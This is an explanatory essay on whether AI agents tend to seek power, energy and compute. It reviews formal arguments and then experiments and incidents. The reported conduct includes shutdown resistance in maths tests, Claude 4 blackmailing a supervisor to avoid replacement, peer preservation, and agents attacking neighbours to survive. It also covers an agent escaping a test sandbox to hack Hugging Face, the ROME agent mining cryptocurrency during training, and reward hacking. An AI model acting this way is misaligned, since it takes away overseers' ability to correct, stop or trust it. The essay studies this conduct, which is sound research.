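Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. New technology may leave more to chance. He uses Russian roulette to show that an agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards staying alive. Before each round, the agent can stop safely or play, with a 1/6 probability of dying. In a two-round game, two of its three possible plans begin by playing. If the agent's desires come from a normal distribution, it plays the first round about 64 percent of the time.

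### Are real goals anything like a random draw?

Because the draws are independent, Gallow's agent might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001 and love one with 1,002. Hardly any goal that people would state or train looks like this. Several readers of an online draft of the paper objected that similar worlds should usually have similar values.

One reader also argued that the model leaves out what makes resources useful, which is that they put an agent in a better position to act later. Gallow replied that his result covers sequences of acts, because the agent is as likely to prefer any one complete plan as any other. The reader answered that almost all the best plans could still begin with the same step. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and 900 of them begin with fetching a battery, there is a 90 percent chance that it fetches the battery first.

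Gallow agrees that an early step gains an advantage when more plans begin with it. He adds that plans for gaining power may leave more to chance, which counts against them. He says he has no idea which effect is larger in a realistic case.

An example where both effects are absent shows how much depends on the draw. A robot on a straight track can charge its battery before it moves. If it charges, it can end up ten metres to the left or ten metres to the right. If it doesn't, it can end up only one metre to the left or right. Charging has no drawback. The robot has two possible destinations whether or not it charges, and no result is uncertain.

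| How we draw the robot's goal | Chance that charging is best |
|---|---|
| An independent value for each of the four results | 50% |
| Stop as close as possible to a random point within 20 metres | 72.5% |
| Go as far as possible in a random direction | 100% |

Gallow's method corresponds to the first row. In the other two rows, both the robot's values and what the battery lets it do depend on distance. The argument from physical requirements relies on this kind of connection between goals and causes. The reply to Gallow therefore succeeds for agents with goals such as delivering objects or making more of something, and his result is a poor guide to those agents.

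However, this reply alone does not establish the pursuit claim. Another reader argued that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one that actual training produces, and that nobody has shown that measure to be dangerous. Training could produce goals that depend on distance along with a strong dislike of theft.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could instead reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, which would strengthen those goals. This could happen only if the system already had such goals and understood that people were supervising it. Gallow ends his paper by calling for research into what desires future systems are likely to have.

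He also answers people who say that a superintelligence would sacrifice little to get resources. That claim assumes something about the agent's desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. If it wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, even a skilful detour to gather resources delays the milk.

This is correct, but an agent's skill still matters. An agent that can build a solar panel in an hour instead of a week uses less time and material, whatever it wants. Its goal determines how much that saving is worth. A paperclip maker planning for the next thousand years would gain from the panel, and would gain more by building it faster. The milk carrier would still be an hour late if it stopped to build one. If an agent objects to stealing the materials, getting better at stealing them doesn't remove the objection. Greater intelligence therefore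 makes agents more likely to pursue resources for some goals, mainly those that concern a distant result and not how the agent reaches it.

### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues also reason about agents with unknown goals, but they predict behavior from the layout of the environment. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward that depends on its current state, and always follows the best strategy. In their main example, it can go to one of three places and cannot come back.

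- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- The left room has two states. The agent can stay in one of them, but it can visit the other only every second step.
- The right room also has two states, and the agent can stay in either.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average if its goal were random:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

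$V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards under reward function $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes the reward at each step count less than the reward at the step before. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and later steps count almost as much as earlier ones. Their formulas then give the middle column below, and a short calculation gives the last column.

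| Where the agent goes | Power there | Chance that this is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right room | 0.67 | 47% |

A single random number between 0 and 1 averages one half, and the larger of two such numbers averages two thirds. About three quarters of these reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown, although fewer than half favour the room with the most power.

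The theorem doesn't assume that the rewards are independent or evenly spread. It applies to any reward function and considers all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. If an assignment makes the left room better than the right, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes the right room better. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the right room as the left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, in which "most reward functions" means that the right room wins or ties. They point out that the vote counts every assignment equally, although designers may be more likely to choose some than others.

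The more alternatives an agent has, the less likely shutdown is to be its best option. If an agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, including shutdown, with independent and similarly distributed rewards, shutdown would be best for only one reward function in 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues conclude that staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

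This result is about where agents finish, and seeking power on the way can mean taking a longer route. In another example, one route keeps three final states within reach, while another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But for two thirds of goals, the agent's favourite final state can be reached by the direct route, so the agent takes it and gives up the third option. Even on this formal definition, an option having more power doesn't imply that most agents will pursue it.

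Later papers relax the assumption that the agent always finds the best strategy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, such as one that accepts any good enough option. The argument is that changing such an agent's goal can redirect it towards other outcomes, and power makes many more outcomes available. Based on this, Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of their training reward, to the extent that they optimise that reward.

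In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider a trained agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Many reward functions fit the training data equally well and differ only on states the agent has not visited. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a new state the agent can keep returning to, the training rewards stay the same. But the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. At a discount rate of 0.99, collecting the same reward at every step would be worth 100 times as much. Counting only the reward functions that fit the training data is closer to real training, because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. It still doesn't tell us which of the remaining goals training would produce.

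### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it supports the wrong claim. If most agents would resist shutdown, that would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that keeps its options open might even want people around. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that removing people can close off options by leaving fewer others to interact with.

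His next objection is that a simple change to the environment would reverse the prediction. He replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. With 100 such states and the random rewards used in the table above, Dreamland would be the best choice for about 97 percent of reward functions. If we accept this prediction, we have an easy way to make AI safe. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, but then we give up the assumption behind the count, because the prediction about shutdown also relied on giving every state its own reward.

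A goal such as making paperclips avoids this problem, since no state in Dreamland contains more paperclips than another. But to predict that a paperclip maker stays out of Dreamland, we have to know that it wants paperclips, and the theorem was supposed to work without knowing the agent's goal.

Thorstad's last objection is that the vote doesn't show how easily any particular agent could have had different values. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions greatly increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to be one. Likewise, an agent whose training led it to accept shutdown may have had no real chance of ending up with the opposite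 values.

This is a serious objection to treating "most" as "probably". Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, writing that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The objection is more reassuring the more reliably training instils the intended values. A well-raised person is a good comparison only if training works about as well as upbringing.

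### What a random agent would choose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is true in the idea of convergence. He assumes that an agent's preferences are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other, rules out no set of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another.

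Tarsney describes an agent's position by its *lotteries*, the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent can bring about from there. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He gives four precise versions of this definition.

| What makes position A more powerful than position B | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and more | More likely to choose A |
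| From any of B's lotteries, A also lets the agent shift a little probability between any outcomes | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and more, once we swap some outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| A allows shifts from all of B's lotteries, once we swap some outcomes | More likely to choose A |

Swapping outcomes lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. For example, a choice between tea and coffee gives more power than a guarantee of cocoa, even though the choice doesn't include cocoa.

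Survival fits the first version if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent can usually also get by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and compute fit the second version if they raise the agent's chance of success at everything it might want. Tarsney acknowledges that this is a considerable idealisation, since real resources don't help with every goal.

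The second version also implies that an agent will accept some risk to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a value of 0.5 from its present position and 0.8 from a more powerful one, and that a failed attempt is worth nothing. It should try as long as the chance of failure is below 37.5 percent. If the more powerful position were worth only 0.51, it should accept a chance of at most about 2 percent. So if we know only that an agent prefers power when it can gain it without risk, we can infer little about how much it would risk for it.

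Most real choices also give up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can predict a random agent's choice in every such case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected value in each position for two kinds of agent.

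| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither position is more powerful for both agents. To predict which position an unknown agent would choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't work that out from the idea of power alone.

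This problem is smaller for an agent that could gain almost complete control over what happens. Whether it was easy or hard to please, it could then bring about its favourite outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that much control unless they already expected an excellent outcome or the attempt had serious downsides. In a world where even the strongest have many rivals, as the most powerful people do now, seeking power is very risky and rules out other options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be much less useful for predicting how agents in that situation will behave.

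An agent that seeks power doesn't necessarily take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

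### Predicting the result without the moves

Under the standard chess rating system, a player rated 800 points above their opponent can expect to score about 99 percent of the points in their games. We can predict this because both players want to win, one is much better at it, and the rules determine what counts as winning.

With an unknown AI system, we may lack the first of these facts, because we don't know what it wants. Physical requirements can partly fill the gap. If $x$ is a prerequisite for the agent's goal, then

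$$P(\text{the agent uses } x) \;\ge\; P(\text{the agent succeeds}).$$

If we think an agent has a 95 percent chance of building a bridge, we should think it has at least a 95 percent chance of using free energy, even if we can't predict what the bridge will look like or how the agent will build it. This prediction doesn't assume that the agent's goals are drawn at random, and Gallow's and Thorstad's objections don't affect it. But it covers only the agent's use of energy, and the agent might use power that its operators supply.

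To predict that an agent will secure its own supply of energy or compute, we also need to know its goal and its circumstances. If it has a long-term physical goal and an unreliable supply that it can improve with little effort, we can predict with some confidence the broad kind of action it will take, such as doing something to keep the power on.

The agent could keep the power on by paying the bill, asking its operators for a backup generator, doing such useful work that nobody wants to switch it off, or seizing a power station. We can sometimes predict very reliably that it will do one of these without knowing which, just as we may be sure that a chess program will win without knowing whether it will sacrifice its queen. The choice of moves in chess matters little outside the game, but whether an AI system pays for its electricity or takes over the grid matters to everybody. To predict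 which it will do, we would need to know what else the system values, what it would have to give up to use each method, and how likely people are to stop it.

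## What AI systems have done when energy, compute or survival was at stake

Language models now do enough work as agents that researchers can test these predictions experimentally. A model that avoids shutdown may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off. But it may also be copying the way people write about danger, or have misunderstood what its user wanted, so the behavior alone doesn't confirm the predictions.

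### Telling a means from an end

An agent that pursues a resource as a means should stop pursuing it when it no longer helps. Let $q_1$ be how often the agent goes after the resource when that would help with its assigned task, and $q_0$ how often it does so when that would not help. Instrumental behaviour shows up as a large gap

$$q_1 - q_0,$$

with $q_0$ near zero. A robot that resists unplugging while the coffee is in the kitchen, and allows it once the cup is on the desk, has a large gap. A robot that resists just as often in both cases has none, so its resistance must come from something else, such as a final goal of staying on.

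The gap means little if the prompt pushes the agent towards the resource, for instance by telling it to succeed no matter what. It is also hard to interpret if the agent suspects a test. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Four explanations for resistance to shutdown come up most often, and they predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

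| Explanation | Shutdown would interrupt the task | The task is finished | The prompt puts shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the goal | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imitation of human writing about survival | Resists | May resist | May resist |
| A habit of finishing tasks, rewarded in training | Resists | Accepts | May resist |
| Misread instructions | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |

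A model that misreads its instructions can still reason correctly from the mistaken goal, so evidence that it misread them is not evidence against instrumental reasoning.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad, reviewing the 2026 version of the study, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

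Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The effect of further instructions is more informative. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 percent when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

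In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resisted. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's. A model counted as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so one that first tried to save its work failed. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
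|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Prompt says complying comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs of the same setup, so its true failure rate there is very probably below 0.3 percent.

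Gemini's written reasoning helps explain the low figure in the first row. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply, Gemini wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 89 percent of the smaller number of failures that followed an advance warning. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. Most players would assume that the challenge was to get the key anyway. Gemini also sometimes did nothing because it interpreted inaction as the way to accept shutdown, and the strict measure counted those runs as failures too.

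Palisade had separately tried clearer instructions, but they did not remove all resistance. The DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wording in their version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that the behaviour depends too much on wording for this test to detect a mild preference for survival, if the models have one.

The results rule out a strong survival drive in these models under these conditions. Such a drive should have caused failures even after the models had finished their maths task, but there were none in 2,000 runs across three models. The same comparison supports instrumental reasoning. Gemini's failure rate was 93 percent when shutdown interrupted the task and zero when it came afterwards, although the advance instructions were the same. The gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$ is large, even if many of the failures were only attempts to hand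 in answers early.

In the discussion that followed, a critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that the models recognised that staying on would help with the maths, but gave more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers partly agreed. He called the behaviour "narrow" instrumental convergence, which starts from a goal in the prompt and ends when the prompt changes. He was worried instead about a model with a goal of its own that lasted from one conversation to the next. If goals come from the prompt, an operator can add a sentence stating which limits take priority.

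The critic replied that a model doesn't need a lasting goal to be dangerous. It could work out in each session that staying running and gathering resources would help with its current task. He also doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, since a sentence about shutdown doesn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example. He predicted that a general sentence about obeying the user's intent would not have removed the resistance. The researcher agreed, but said this was because the model could not tell what the user intended in such an odd situation.

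They agree about what happened but disagree about how well written limits will hold as models improve. Better models should understand the limits better, but they should also find more workarounds that the limits don't cover, and a maths test can't show which effect will be larger.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer from Palisade's study that models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The study used one task, in which nothing the models did could cause serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. Grok 4's behavior is the hardest to explain as a misreading of instructions, because it resisted 67 percent of the time even when told to comply at the expense of its task. A trained habit of finishing tasks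 would fit that figure better, though strong enough wording overcame the habit.

### Resistance when survival would not help

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

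Anthropic's researchers then removed the obvious instrumental reason to avoid replacement. In another version of the scenario, the models had no explicit goal, and the emails described a replacement system that had exactly the same priorities as the old one and would perform better, so the old system's survival was worth nothing to any goal the two shared. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, which makes $q_0$ high.

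The models' written reasoning varied. Some hardly considered the replacement and argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities, which would give them an instrumental reason to avoid being replaced after all. Some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or made up an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. Imitation is a plausible one, because the models learned from a great deal of fiction, and a scenario with a secret, a deadline and a guilty executive resembles a thriller. They may have continued it the way thrillers usually go.

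Models have also acted to keep other AI models from being shut down, a behaviour called "peer preservation" in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). They did this more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns, such as protecting loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such an aversion could be a side effect of safety training, which teaches models not to cause harm. Omohundro's argument doesn't predict peer preservation unless the other model is useful for the task.

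### Agents that must gather energy to live

Sugarscape is a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in control of the agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* An agent uses one unit of energy per step when it stays still and two when it moves. It gains 50 units by stepping on a food square and dies if it runs out of energy. The prompt gives the agent these rules and a list of possible actions, but no goal. The actions include sharing energy, reproducing and killing a neighbour to take its energy.

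In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Twenty units last 20 steps for an agent that stands still, so killing the other agent could extend its life by at most 20 steps. In a separate experiment, agents did have a task, which was to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. According to the prompt, they had to cross a poisoned area to reach it and would die soon after stepping on the poison.

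| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

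Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which is consistent with six trials per model. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap between the two attack columns as large as GPT-4o's about 8 percent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a genuine survival instinct. They argue that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was a player in a simulation game because it no longer took the threat seriously. Imitation explains the drop at least as well, because the added sentence changes what sort of text the model is continuing, and characters in a friendly game kill less readily than characters in a survival story. The prompt also instructs each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages it to write like a person in danger. One agent wrote "No hard feelings" after announcing that low energy forced it to attack.

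We can't tell from the attacks whether the models valued survival as a means, because the agents had no assigned task that surviving would help them complete. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of its trials. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 don't fit that pattern.

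The treasure experiment is more useful because it sets survival against a task. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku all went for the treasure every time. With poison in the way, each did so in only a third of trials. If there were six trials per model, compliance fell from 18 out of 18 to 6 out of 18, which is far too big a change to be luck. (GPT-4o mini managed only half of its trials on the safe route, so its result means less.)

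An agent that cared only about the treasure would have entered the poison, because there was no other route. Staying alive outside it did nothing for the task, just as staying intact did nothing for the bomb-disposal robot. The refusals are therefore evidence for something other than instrumental reasoning. They may come from human writing, in which people avoid poison. They may also reflect a sensible guess about the instructions, since few users would want an agent to destroy itself for a hopeless task. The task may well have been hopeless, since the models that always complied advanced about 6.7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them halfway.

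GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went in every time, putting the goal ahead of survival. This is expected under the instrumental argument, in which survival matters only as a means to the goal, whereas a survival instinct would have kept them out. Two of the three had also never attacked a neighbour.

Masumori and Ikegami also observed agents when food was plentiful. In 200 steps, a lone agent run by GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 units of energy, although moving at every step would have used only 400. It had little else to do, so this reflects the environment more than greed. In a longer simulation with a limit of 60 agents, those run by GPT-4o kept exploring, while those run by GPT-4.1 mini largely stopped moving once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce. Claude also stopped after its failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

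### Agents that left their test environments

Real incidents have an advantage over these experiments because nobody planted a temptation for the agent to find. But they have no control condition, so it is harder to establish why the agent behaved as it did.

*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI left a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of its models' usual restrictions to find out what they could do. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions. Brinsa stresses that the models were taking part in a test of hacking ability and had not developed a political agenda.

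Anthropic has made similar admissions. Sam (2026) writes in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that the best models of both companies hacked outside sites several times during internal security tests. Sam says this could mean either that the laboratories ran their tests carelessly or that their models are close to escaping human control. The laboratories broadly take the second view and have called for a coordinated slowdown, while more cynical observers suspect a publicity stunt.

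Poor isolation explains how an agent could get out, but not why it kept going. Its task partly explains that. An agent that has to break into computers may attack whatever it can reach, in which case it did the assigned activity in the wrong place. If it instead needed something on Hugging Face's systems to complete the exercise, the break-in was a means to its goal, and the incident is a good example of instrumental behaviour. In either case, the agent crossed a boundary that its operators took for granted, but it need not have wanted freedom, or more computing power for its own sake.

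### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, an open-source AI agent for programming and similar work, describes an earlier incident that directly involved compute. Early one morning during ROME's training, the Alibaba Cloud firewall protecting the servers reported a burst of violations. Something on the training servers was trying to reach internal systems and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

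The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred across several training runs, they compared the times with their own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. They also saw in the logs that the agent had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened a connection to a computer outside the network, which could have weakened the team's control over the system.

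The incident is weaker evidence for Omohundro's prediction than it first appears. *Let It Flow* states that no prompt had asked for this behaviour and that the tasks did not require it. The training tasks came with tests that checked ROME's work, and cryptocurrency would not normally help a program pass them. Mining also took processors away from training. On that account, the agent acquired a resource that did not help with its assigned goal, so the incident raises $q_0$ instead of $q_1$.

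Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* agrees that ROME made no conscious decision to go rogue, but explains the mining differently, as a way to earn a high score in pursuit of the agent's objective. The technical report is a little ambiguous, since it calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. If mining had raised ROME's scores, episodes that included it should have scored higher than similar ones that didn't. Live Science's explanation needs that evidence, but the report's account of the incident doesn't make the comparison. Live Science may be right, though the report's wording seems to count against this explanation.

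ROME's cryptocurrency mining may have a more ordinary explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts, which can include useless steps. ROME had also learned from very large amounts of code and from records of people and other models using computers. Instructions for mining are common on the internet, and an agent that tries out commands will sometimes produce familiar ones that don't help with its task.

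A direct test would run the same agent on two sets of tasks, one where extra computing power raises the score and one where it makes no difference. If the agent mined cryptocurrency or borrowed processors only for the first set, it would be treating compute as a means to a higher score. ROME's developers gave priority to safety training. They built tasks with hidden security traps and paired them with examples of an agent completing them safely.

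### What varied training rewards

Reinforcement learning is also central to the most general account of where such behaviour might come from. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, examines why some traits become more common during the process. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait spread. The aim is to replace a largely verbal debate with testable quantities.

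The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across many environments. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment can be beaten by its own local trick, and one general strategy works in all of them. The model is initially much less likely to use the general strategy, so that strategy starts with a score of −5 and each trick starts at 0. Each success adds 0.1 to the score of the strategy that produced it. For simplicity, the general strategy has 100 successes in total and the tricks have 100 between them, both spread across the environments.

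| Number of environments | Final score of each local trick | Final score of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |

With one training environment, the trick beats the general strategy. With ten, each trick gets a tenth of the practice, while the general strategy gets practice in all ten and overtakes the tricks despite its poor start. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end if training is varied enough, even when it is made very unlikely at the start.

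Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high score and acting on the answer. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Its example of hacking without seeking is a boat that learned to spin in circles because this scored well, although it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking. It might consider cheating on a programming test, conclude that the grader would probably notice, and write the program properly, so its behaviour looks fine as long as it believes somebody is checking.

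How far this supports the argument about energy and compute depends on what training environments have in common. They all score the model, so thinking about the score can help in any of them. Hardly any require the model to secure its own electricity, because the operators supply it. Such training puts no direct pressure on a model to seek power supplies, but it does reward finishing the task, and an agent that lets an obstacle stop it will usually score badly. Training could therefore produce a general habit of working around interruptions, which could later show up as resistance to shutdown. That would fit Grok 4's behaviour in the maths test.

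By the same reasoning, the prediction would become stronger if developers trained agents on long projects with budgets and the agents that obtained more computing time did better. Obtaining computing time would then be a strategy that works across environments. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its task requires and getting it. It could then apply that strategy to electricity the first time its supply was in doubt.

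Evidence on reward-seeking in actual models is mixed so far. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a way to detect it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning and trained each on invented documents about what its grader and others, such as its users, liked. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

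One failed replication on a different model counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't overturn the result for o3. Both outcomes are consistent with the framework, under which the result depends on how varied the training was and how likely the model was to think about reward beforehand. To test the framework with either result, researchers would have to measure both factors in both models.
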